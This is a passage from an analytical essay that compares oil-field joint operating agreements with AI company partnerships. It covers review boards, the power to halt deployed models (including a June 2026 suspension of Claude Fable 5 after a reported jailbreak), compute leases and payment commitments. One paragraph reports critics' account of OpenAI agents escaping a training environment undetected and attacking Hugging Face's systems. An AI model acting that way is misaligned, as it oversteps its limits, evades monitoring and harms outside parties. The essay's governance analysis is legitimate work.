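OpenAI, too, has been accused of avoiding reviews, including several times at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. She did not believe him, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). Former director Tasha McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, needed an internal safety review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

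Musk runs a competing AI company and had an obvious interest in this evidence, though Murati testified under oath. The press reports describe an internal board or an internal review, so it is unclear whether the joint board with Microsoft was involved.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified on 7 May that the company had become more focused on commercial products, Piedmont Exedra reported. She said the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, along with another safety team. Her testimony was more about the company's priorities than any particular vote, but a review board depends on people with the time and independence to prepare its evidence. If they leave, the board can keep all its formal powers and still approve a dangerous model because nobody has found the problem.

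The accusations about Bing and GPT-4 Turbo also point to a problem with how reviews are triggered. A committee can vote only on what somebody brings to it, and the company that wants a release has a reason to decide that no review is necessary. Every partner's right to call a meeting helps only if the partners hear about the release in time. A better contract would require notice of every new model and every test on the public, even one limited to a single country or product.

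Partners could also ask outsiders to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar for a commercial question in October 2025. Some of Microsoft's exclusive rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), so both companies had a stake in how that milestone was judged. Their new agreement gave the decision to an independent panel of experts instead of OpenAI's board, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

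### Does the joint board still exist?

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced whether the Deployment Safety Board survived the contract changes of October 2025 and April 2026. The most relevant recent document is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026). Under it, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a model. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework does not mention the joint board or give OpenAI a vote.

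That omission is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists, because the framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft substantially retrains it, normally with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. OpenAI's models could still go through a joint review when Microsoft sells them largely unchanged.

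OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's own process for assessing risks before deployment. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee that can supposedly halt a release, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). If these separate processes have replaced the joint board, each company can still refuse to release a model, but neither has a vote on the other's releases.

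### What investors can vote on

An oil company's share of a field gives it a vote on the operating committee. A shareholder's vote covers much less, usually just the election of directors and a few major changes, such as a merger. Managers decide what the company sells, so even a cloud company with ordinary voting shares in a developer would not normally vote on a model's release.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. Under a JOA that required at least 70% of the vote to pass a decision, Microsoft would have needed more than 30% to block one, so it would have lost its veto through this dilution.

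Contractual rights do not shrink when a company issues new shares. When OpenAI announced more funding and new partners in February 2026, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in the news changed the terms of their relationship (Microsoft, 2026). A cloud company that wants a lasting say over releases would therefore do better to negotiate for it in the service contract than to rely on its shareholding.

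The consultation rights that the FTC found in the cloud companies' deals are much weaker than a vote, because a developer can listen to an objection and release the model anyway. The control rights may be stronger, but their value for safety depends on what they cover. The right to block a sale of the company, for example, would not let a cloud company stop a dangerous release.

### Who has the votes at Anthropic

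Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives far more detail on who can vote on what. It was filed on 2 November and describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
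| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, so neither company could use them to delay a model or replace a director. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares could gain voting rights that Amazon lacked.

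The founders' Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so the founders decide any general matter that needs a simple majority. Class A shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares the company issues. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which in effect leaves the decision to the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days.

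Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They do not vote on releases. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to work through the directors they had chosen, who could instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take too long to prevent a release planned for the following week, and the trustees would first have to learn of the danger.

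The trustees' expertise matters for the same reason. The prospectus says the Trust is intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg, its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Judging by the trustees' main careers, that seems fair, although they can take advice from specialists.

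Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The opening pages of the prospectus are consistent with this claim but do not establish it. According to those pages, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and employees' Class E shares carry votes on certain limited matters. This wording leaves room for exceptions in which founders and employees could act together. In ordinary elections, however, the founders' votes count only towards the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders cannot outvote the trustees when the trustees fill a seat.

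The claim is more plausible if it means that founders and employees could together change the Trust's powers. The Trust would then be a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run Anthropic, who could agree among themselves to remove its authority. A partner's veto under a JOA is usually more secure, because the others need that partner's signature to amend the contract.

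## Who can stop a model already in use

On 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 men. For at least forty minutes after the explosion, two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into a pipeline system they shared with Piper.

*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes the sequence, drawing on Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Oil from Piper, Tartan and Claymore normally flowed to a terminal in Orkney. A valve on Piper's export line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms ran back onto Piper and fed a large fire around its gas pipelines. The first of those pipelines burst at about 22:20, twenty minutes after the first explosion. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. The explosion had cut communications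 between the platforms, which delayed both shutdowns.

Stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but venting the gas pipelines almost certainly would not have, because the other platforms could not have emptied them in time. Macleod and Richardson consider Piper doomed once the first gas pipeline burst. If so, the people running Tartan and Claymore had about twenty minutes to stop their own production because of a fire on another platform that they knew very little about.

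British law had required a manager in charge of each offshore installation since 1971. But Texaco ran the Tartan platform while Occidental ran Piper and Claymore, and no manager offshore seems to have had authority over all three.

Occidental also had a financial reason not to shut Piper down earlier. A survivor named Rae told a National Academies workshop that the platform usually closed for three to six weeks in summer while crews tested its safety valves. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider closing it, so the company tried to do the work while the platform was running. The leak probably came from a place where workers had removed one of those valves.

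### The right to stop work offshore

After the inquiry, the British government told Parliament that the operator would keep primary responsibility for safety and would have to prepare a comprehensive safety case (Hansard, 1990). American rules are more specific about who can stop the work. They date from *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a regulation from BSEE, the federal agency for offshore safety.

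Current US federal regulations (eCFR) require companies to give all personnel stop-work authority, which lets them stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent danger. The danger can be anything that someone could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so a worker does not have to prove that an accident would have happened. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey at once, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops safely.

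Restarting work is harder than stopping it, because only one person can allow it. Each facility must have an identified person with "ultimate work authority", and work can resume only when that person decides the danger is over. Someone must record the decision in writing. If several facilities are attached and working together, or working near each other on the same operation, one person must have ultimate authority over all of them. In an emergency, that person can take whatever action they judge most effective.

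It is unclear whether the rule would cover platforms like Piper and Tartan, which were connected only by pipelines. But it deals with the same problem, which is that each manager may know who is in charge locally while nobody is in charge of the whole system.

These powers come from regulation, not from the partners' JOA. Under the AIPN form, stopping work that has already begun usually requires a committee vote. A deckhand on an American platform who sees gas escaping can stop work without a vote, and the co-owners cannot vote to remove that authority. An oil company can therefore negotiate a JOA that lacks a good procedure for emergency stops and still rely on regulation to provide one.

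AI partners have no such rule. After its agents attacked another company's systems in 2026, OpenAI urged California's governor to add shutdown controls to the state's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company. Until a law requires such controls, partners that want them have to write them into their contracts.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case so far of companies withdrawing a released frontier model was in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

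Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials about the jailbreak on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern himself.

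Officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not do so. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21pm barring all foreign nationals from the models, including its own foreign employees.

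The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. AWS runs the model on Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access there. It asked AWS to do so for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the AWS status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS posted the notice at 9:26pm Eastern time, about four hours after the order arrived, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm.

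The government forced the suspension, Anthropic's management extended it to everyone, and at least one cloud company carried out part of it. Amazon prompted the suspension, though its only public comment was that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Amazon was Anthropic's investor, its supplier and the operator of Fable on Bedrock, yet it went to the government. It is unclear whether Amazon's contract allowed it to suspend Fable on Bedrock for safety reasons. Even if it did, customers could still have used the model on Google Cloud or bought it directly from Anthropic, whereas a government order could cover every channel at once. Amazon also sells its own AI models, so other companies had some reason to suspect its motives, although that does not make its finding wrong.

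Accounts differ on how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

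The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft was to follow "as quickly as possible". The shutdown had covered all the channels within hours, while the restart went one channel at a time. This sequence is roughly right for safety, though here it seems to have resulted more from logistics than from design.

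Since then, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

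Agreeing on the scale in advance could prevent another argument like the one on 12 June, but the draft differs from stop-work authority in two ways. Offshore, work stops before the person in charge decides whether the danger is real, whereas the draft requires the danger to be confirmed before any countermeasure is taken. The countermeasure could also be a new filter, so the model could stay online even at the highest score.

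### How far the government's power goes

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it keeps the letters private and had never sent one this broad.

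The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

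The more important legal question is whether remote use counts as an export. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not a copy of the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think existing law does not. If they are right, the government had no power to stop Fable in this way.

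Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order partly on that ground. Now that the controls have ended, the court may have little left to decide, so the legal question could remain open until the next order. A company that receives one on a Friday evening will probably comply before contesting it.

The government can also act before a full release. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, so the government did not need a formal order, and no court would test whether it could have required the limit.

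In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans and the government refused any restrictions. The designation targeted Anthropic as a supplier to the armed forces and did not take Claude away from the public.

The courts have split over designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according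 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and that ability presumably includes switching them off. A customer who might be relying on a model in a war is alarmed that its developer can halt it, even though this reassures people who worry about the model. AI partners that sell to hospitals, power companies or armies will face a similar objection. They could answer it by promising these customers notice of a shutdown, or a safer replacement model, whenever the danger allows.

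### The developer and its safety committee

A developer's managers have the simplest right to stop a model, because they decide what their company sells and can close its service without a partner's permission. To stop the model on channels that another company operates, they need either a contractual right or that company's cooperation. AWS cooperated in June, but a government order backed the request and Amazon itself had raised the alarm. A developer acting alone might wait much longer if the cloud company thought the danger was exaggerated.

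Managers also have the strongest reasons to keep selling a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to check them. The committee belongs to the OpenAI nonprofit, which controls the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers. OpenAI signed it in October 2025 so that the state would not object to OpenAI's restructuring.

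Under the memorandum, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model is acceptable under the company's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The campaign Not For Private Gain considers this rule the most important of OpenAI's twenty concessions to California and Delaware.

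The committee's power to halt a model is much stronger than the power a non-operator has under most JOAs. The committee does not need the votes of a set share of participating interests, and it does not have to share the cost of the halt. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

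It is unclear whether the power covers a model already in use. The memorandum mentions halting a "release", which most naturally means preventing one. However, the wider power to require measures that reduce a risk could include withdrawal, and the committee's duties extend to "model development and deployment". The committee would have a good argument that it can withdraw a model, but it would be better not to have to rely on that argument in an emergency. A few words about suspending released models would have settled the point.

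Microsoft did not sign the memorandum. If the committee ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI would have to stop its own service, but what happened to the copies Microsoft runs would depend on the contract between the two companies. Their joint Deployment Safety Board might have dealt with this in the past, but it may no longer exist.

The committee also needs information from the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. What he learns this way may lag behind what the engineers know.

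The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition, that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met it in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

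The same critics point to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's formal powers did not help because nobody had noticed what was happening. This was a failure of monitoring, so it provides little evidence about whether the committee would use its power when it had the facts.

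California has some ability to protect the committee, since neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The wording on the committee's authority is less firm. OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but it also promised to tell the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could therefore argue that it may change the committee's powers as long as it gives notice.

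### Taking away the computers

A cloud company that runs a model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, can stop serving it with a few technical changes. Other cloud companies only rent out the machines on which the developer runs the model. They may not be able to distinguish that model from everything else the developer is running, so their main threat is to take back the machines.

In May 2026, SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, noted that the official announcement contained no such condition and it was unclear whether the contract did.

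If the condition exists only in Musk's post, Anthropic could reasonably deny having agreed to it. If the condition is in the contract, the parties could argue for months about what "harm humanity" means. One company might apply the phrase to a model that helps with a cyberattack, and another to a model whose politics it dislikes. Musk also runs a competing AI business, which is a good reason to want a narrower test or an outside judge.

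SpaceX has a clearer right to end the lease. Under the terms in its stock-market filing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either party could give the 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the computers back if supply became very tight.

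The arrangement has since grown. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI division, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are ready. Neither side can cancel before initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' written notice. If notice can be given only after those periods end, SpaceX could not use this right to take back any machines until April 2027.

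Ninety days is a sensible period for moving a business to other computers but far too long for an emergency. Allowing an orderly departure conflicts with stopping the model, because it gives the developer time to keep the model running somewhere else.

Even an immediate withdrawal of computing power might not stop the model. Suppose Developer rents 100 units, using 25 to serve customers and 75 for research. If a provider withdraws 40 units, Developer can still serve all its customers on the remaining 60 by cutting research to 35. To force the model offline, providers would have to withdraw more than 75 units between them.

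The example is simplified, since moving a model takes work and some machines suit one task better than another, but its proportions are plausible. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its models to customers in the first half of 2026 and several times as much on computing for research. It also rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller suppliers. If one supplier withdrew, it would therefore be more likely to delay Anthropic's next model than to remove the current one. The delay could matter for safety in the long run, but it would not help the victims of an attack already under way.

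An investor has even less power to stop a model already in use. Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary voting rights, so their main financial leverage is to withhold future funding, to the extent their agreements permit. A developer with plenty of cash could ignore that threat for months.

| Party | Legal basis | What it can switch off | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | Control of its own business, and contracts with the clouds | Its own service, and other channels if the clouds cooperate | About four hours in June 2026 | Lost sales while computing bills continue |
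| OpenAI's safety committee | Memorandum with California and a contract with the company | New releases, and arguably models in use | Unknown, and dependent on what it hears | Falls on the company |
| Cloud that runs the model | Physical control, plus any right in its contract | Its own channel only | Probably hours | Lost fees and possible breach of contract |
| Cloud that rents out machines | Right to end the lease | The machines, not the weights | 90 days' notice for SpaceX, after a fixed period | Lost rent |
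| Investor | Conditions on future funding | Nothing directly | Months | A weaker company and a less valuable stake |
| Government | Export-control law, in a disputed reading | Every channel, in practice | About four and a half hours from order to shutdown | Falls on the developer and its customers |

American offshore rules require a single person with clear authority over all the connected facilities. Nobody in the table has equivalent authority, though the developer comes closest. Partners could give the developer that role by having every cloud company agree to suspend a model within, say, two hours of the developer's request. They would also need a way for a cloud company to stop the model if the developer hesitates. A cloud company could have the right to suspend the model everywhere for three days. The suspension would then end unless an independent assessor extended it. The time limit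 would reduce the damage from a false alarm or a competitor's bad faith.

### Bills that continue during a halt

Legal authority to stop a model is of little use to a company that cannot afford to stop it. Anthropic has promised minimum payments to three of its cloud partners "regardless of actual usage". Zinner lists at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033 and about $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033, on top of the $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

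Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon averages more than $900 million a month over ten years. A short suspension would not necessarily increase the total. Anthropic could use less of Amazon's capacity for three weeks and make up the spending later, while other Claude models kept running. A long halt of its most popular models would be much harder to absorb.

Suppose Developer's model brings in $10 million a day in sales and needs computers that cost $5 million a day. If Developer pays only for the computers it uses, suspending the model costs it $5 million a day, because it loses the sales but saves on the computers. If it has to pay for the computers anyway, suspension costs it the full $10 million a day. A twenty-day suspension therefore costs Developer $100 million under the first arrangement and $200 million under the second.

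The risk of losing customers adds to the pressure to keep a model running. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, meanwhile, has committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, and it told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments. A customer who switches to a competitor during a halt may not return when it ends.

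Investors' conditions also give Anthropic a reason not to suspend a model. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets for the previous twelve months. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's targets in the past, so an ordinary suspension might not affect the funding. The targets would matter most after a long suspension, when Anthropic would need the money more.

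Anthropic believed the jailbreak was minor and had test results to support that view, and nothing here shows that it kept Fable running on 12 June because of its bills. But the payments give a developer a financial reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation when the evidence is mixed, much as Occidental had when it put off closing Piper for the summer.

If an oil venture under a JOA shut down, Cloud and Investor would still pay their shares of its standing costs. Under a minimum-payment contract, Developer pays the whole bill, and pays it to Cloud. Cloud can therefore call for caution at little expense to itself, because Developer would pay for any shutdown that followed.

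The minimum payments to Google and Amazon are subject to certain exceptions, but it is unclear whether a safety halt is one of them. AI partners could agree to suspend part of the minimum payment while a model is offline for safety reasons. Cloud would need some protection, since Developer might claim a safety problem to reduce its payments when demand was weak. The agreement could grant the relief only if Developer withdrew the model from every channel, including the profitable ones, and an outside assessor agreed that the danger justified the withdrawal.

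## Going ahead without a partner

An oil company that loses a vote on a new well can often drill it anyway, because most JOAs let co-owners carry out work that the others have declined, at their own expense. Desbarats, Todesco and Royer, in *Sole Risk Provisions in Joint Operating Agreements for Unconventional Oil and Gas*, explain that these clauses rest on the principle that, as far as practicable, no co-owner should have to join work it has not approved or be able to prevent work that another wants to do. Without such a clause, a co-owner's rights can be unclear. In Canada, a co-owner that produced oil without everyone's consent might face an injunction or have to share the profits.

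In an AI partnership, the same freedom could let one company release a model that its partners thought dangerous.

### Losing the vote and leaving the project

*The impact of sole-risk and non-consent clauses on Joint Operating Agreements* (Althiyabi, 2023) explains two clauses that deal with work only some of the partners want. If a proposal fails to reach the pass mark, a sole-risk clause lets its supporters go ahead without the others. If a proposal passes, a non-consent clause lets an outvoted party stay out and not pay for the work.

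Suppose Developer proposes a $100 million well, and proposals need 65% of the vote to pass. If Cloud and Investor both vote against it, the proposal fails, and Developer can drill only under a sole-risk clause. If only Investor objects, the proposal passes with 85%, and Investor needs a non-consent clause to avoid paying its $15 million share of the cost.

Non-consent clauses are the more controversial of the two. Critics argue that a vote means little if the losers can always opt out, and the remaining partners may face bills much larger than they expected. Some JOAs therefore exclude the most expensive projects from the clause.

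The distinction matters less in the American onshore form, which has no committee vote to win or lose.

### From notice to payback

Under the 1982 AAPL form, a company that wants to drill a well sends the other parties written notice of its location, depth, target and estimated cost. They have thirty days to reply, or forty-eight hours if the proposal is to rework or deepen an existing well and a rig is already on site, and failing to reply counts as declining.

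The proposer then tells the willing parties how much of the cost they have covered. Each can choose to pay just its own share or to take on part of the uncovered cost as well. If too much remains uncovered, the proposer can withdraw. Otherwise, work must begin within ninety days of the end of the notice period, or the proposer has to issue a new notice.

If Investor declines the $100 million well and the other two cover its $15 million share in proportion to their interests, Developer pays about $70.6 million and Cloud about $29.4 million. If the well is dry, Developer and Cloud also pay to plug it and restore the site, and Investor loses nothing.

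When work starts, Investor gives up its share of the well's output until the other two have recovered a fixed multiple of the costs they carried. The form leaves the multiple blank for the parties to fill in. At 300%, Developer and Cloud take the first $45 million of Investor's share, after taxes, royalties and running costs. Because that share is 15%, the well has to earn $300 million after those deductions before Investor receives anything. Investor's interest then returns automatically.

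| Well's earnings after running costs | Investor if it joins | Investor if it declines | Partners' result from carrying Investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loses $15 million | No gain or loss | Lose $15 million |
| $100 million | Breaks even | No gain or loss | Break even |
| $300 million | Gains $30 million | No gain or loss | Gain $30 million |
| $500 million | Gains $60 million | Gains $30 million | Gain $30 million |

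Investor can never lose money by declining, but it gives up $30 million if the well is very profitable. Developer and Cloud risk $15 million on Investor's behalf to gain at most $30 million. If the well will either fail completely or earn at least $300 million, carrying Investor is a fair bet when the chance of success is one in three. At a multiple of 500%, it is a fair bet when the chance is one in five.

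This arithmetic helps explain why riskier wells have higher multiples. Desbarats and colleagues give the usual figures in western Canada as 300% for a well near a proven one and 500% for an exploratory well. A Texas court upheld a 400% multiple in *Hamilton v. Texas Oil & Gas* (1982), reasoning that without it the absent parties could "participate in the venture risk free". A party that declines a well has not broken the contract, so the multiple is not a penalty for breach, which courts sometimes refuse to enforce.

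The AIPN's international forms are harsher. A party that wants to come back in must pay its share of the costs plus a premium, either at once or by covering the others' later bills. For exploratory wells, a premium of 1,000% is not uncommon. If the parties calculated it on Investor's own share, Investor would pay $15 million in costs plus a $150 million premium. Under the AIPN's 2014 form for shale and similar resources, Investor would have only thirty days to decide after receiving a plan to appraise the discovery, or sixty after receiving a plan to develop it. If it let the deadlines pass, it would lose its rights in the surrounding area as well as the well.

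These terms probably explain why Canadian companies often drill alone, while companies outside North America rarely do. Even the Canadian multiples can amount to a permanent loss for a partner that stays out of a shale well, because the well's output typically falls by 60 to 80% in its first year and it may never pay back three times its cost.

### What partners cannot do alone

Partners usually cannot use these clauses for work that would interfere with a project the group has already approved, or for work the group has promised to the government, which every partner must help pay for. Under the AIPN's 2014 form, before going ahead alone, a company must put its proposal to the operating committee, vote for it and lose the vote.

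The Canadian form bars independent work on an existing well if the work would pose health, safety or environmental risks. Of these forms, it comes closest to a safety veto over a partner acting alone, but the bar does not cover drilling a new well.

Permission to go ahead without a partner also expires. The Norwegian government's *Agreement Concerning Petroleum Activities* gives the participants twelve months to begin the project, after which the parties return to the position they would be in if nobody had proposed it. A time limit would be useful in AI because a developer might change a model after its partners had declined to join a release, and their refusal should apply only to the version they had seen.

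The partners also have to agree on what kind of work they are doing. In *Ithaca Energy v North Sea Energy* (2012), two companies wanted to drill in the Jacky oil field, and a third, North Sea Energy, refused to pay. Its contract let it stay out of appraisal wells, which companies drill to learn about a discovery before deciding whether to invest more. According to Althiyabi, the English High Court looked at the well's main purpose and did not treat the committee's label as decisive. The plan included no pause to study the results before completing the well for production. The court concluded that the well was not an appraisal well, so North Sea Energy had to pay.

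AI partners could have the same argument over whether something is a test or a release. Microsoft's trial of its Bing chatbot in India might have counted as either. A judge following the court's approach would ask whether Microsoft meant to study the results before deciding to go further, even if Microsoft called the trial a test. But a test on the public can hurt people whatever its purpose, so a safety clause should depend on who can use the model.

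Under the 1982 form, an operator that declines a project must still do the work for the other partners if a rig is on site. If AI partners copied that rule, a developer that thought a model was too dangerous to release might have to serve it for the partners who disagreed.

### Protecting those who stayed out

Companies that drill alone normally promise to indemnify (reimburse) the others for claims and losses that the work causes. The indemnity in the AIPN's 2014 form covers environmental damage, lost production and reservoir damage, while the Canadian form excludes lost profits and reservoir damage.

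Lawyers disagree about how far the promise should protect companies that stayed out of a project. Some argue for full protection because these companies did nothing to cause the loss. Others argue for less protection if a company used a non-consent clause to leave an approved project, since it would have shared the loss if the contract had required it to take part. The second argument makes some sense if the company left to save money, but much less if it left because it thought the project was dangerous, since it would then pay for the accident it had warned about.

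An indemnity is also worth only what the company behind it can pay. Desbarats and colleagues report that JOAs rarely require participants to set money aside or provide a guarantee, and that such provisions are usually ambiguous when they appear. Althiyabi raises the more extreme possibility that the government might cancel everyone's rights to the field because of how one company drilled its well. The losses could be more than that company could pay, and most JOAs do not deal with this possibility. In AI, a government could respond to one partner's release by restricting the model everywhere, as the American government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

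The Goldie well in New Zealand shows both the value and the danger of letting a small partner drill alone. Ngatoro Energy, which owned 5% of the venture, proposed the well in February 2000, lost the vote, drilled at its own risk a year later and found oil and gas. Shell then bought back in. It later sold its interest to Greymouth, which fell out with Ngatoro over how to run the well.

In 2003 the High Court confirmed that Ngatoro could keep all the oil revenue until it had received $18.5 million, six times the cost of the work. It would then receive 40% until it had recovered a further $9.7 million, and 5% after that. Ngatoro had been right about the oil when the owners of the other 95% were wrong, but the court also found that it had run the well with gross negligence and in material breach of its duties. Greymouth still failed to recover its lost profits, although the court left open a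 claim for exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer.
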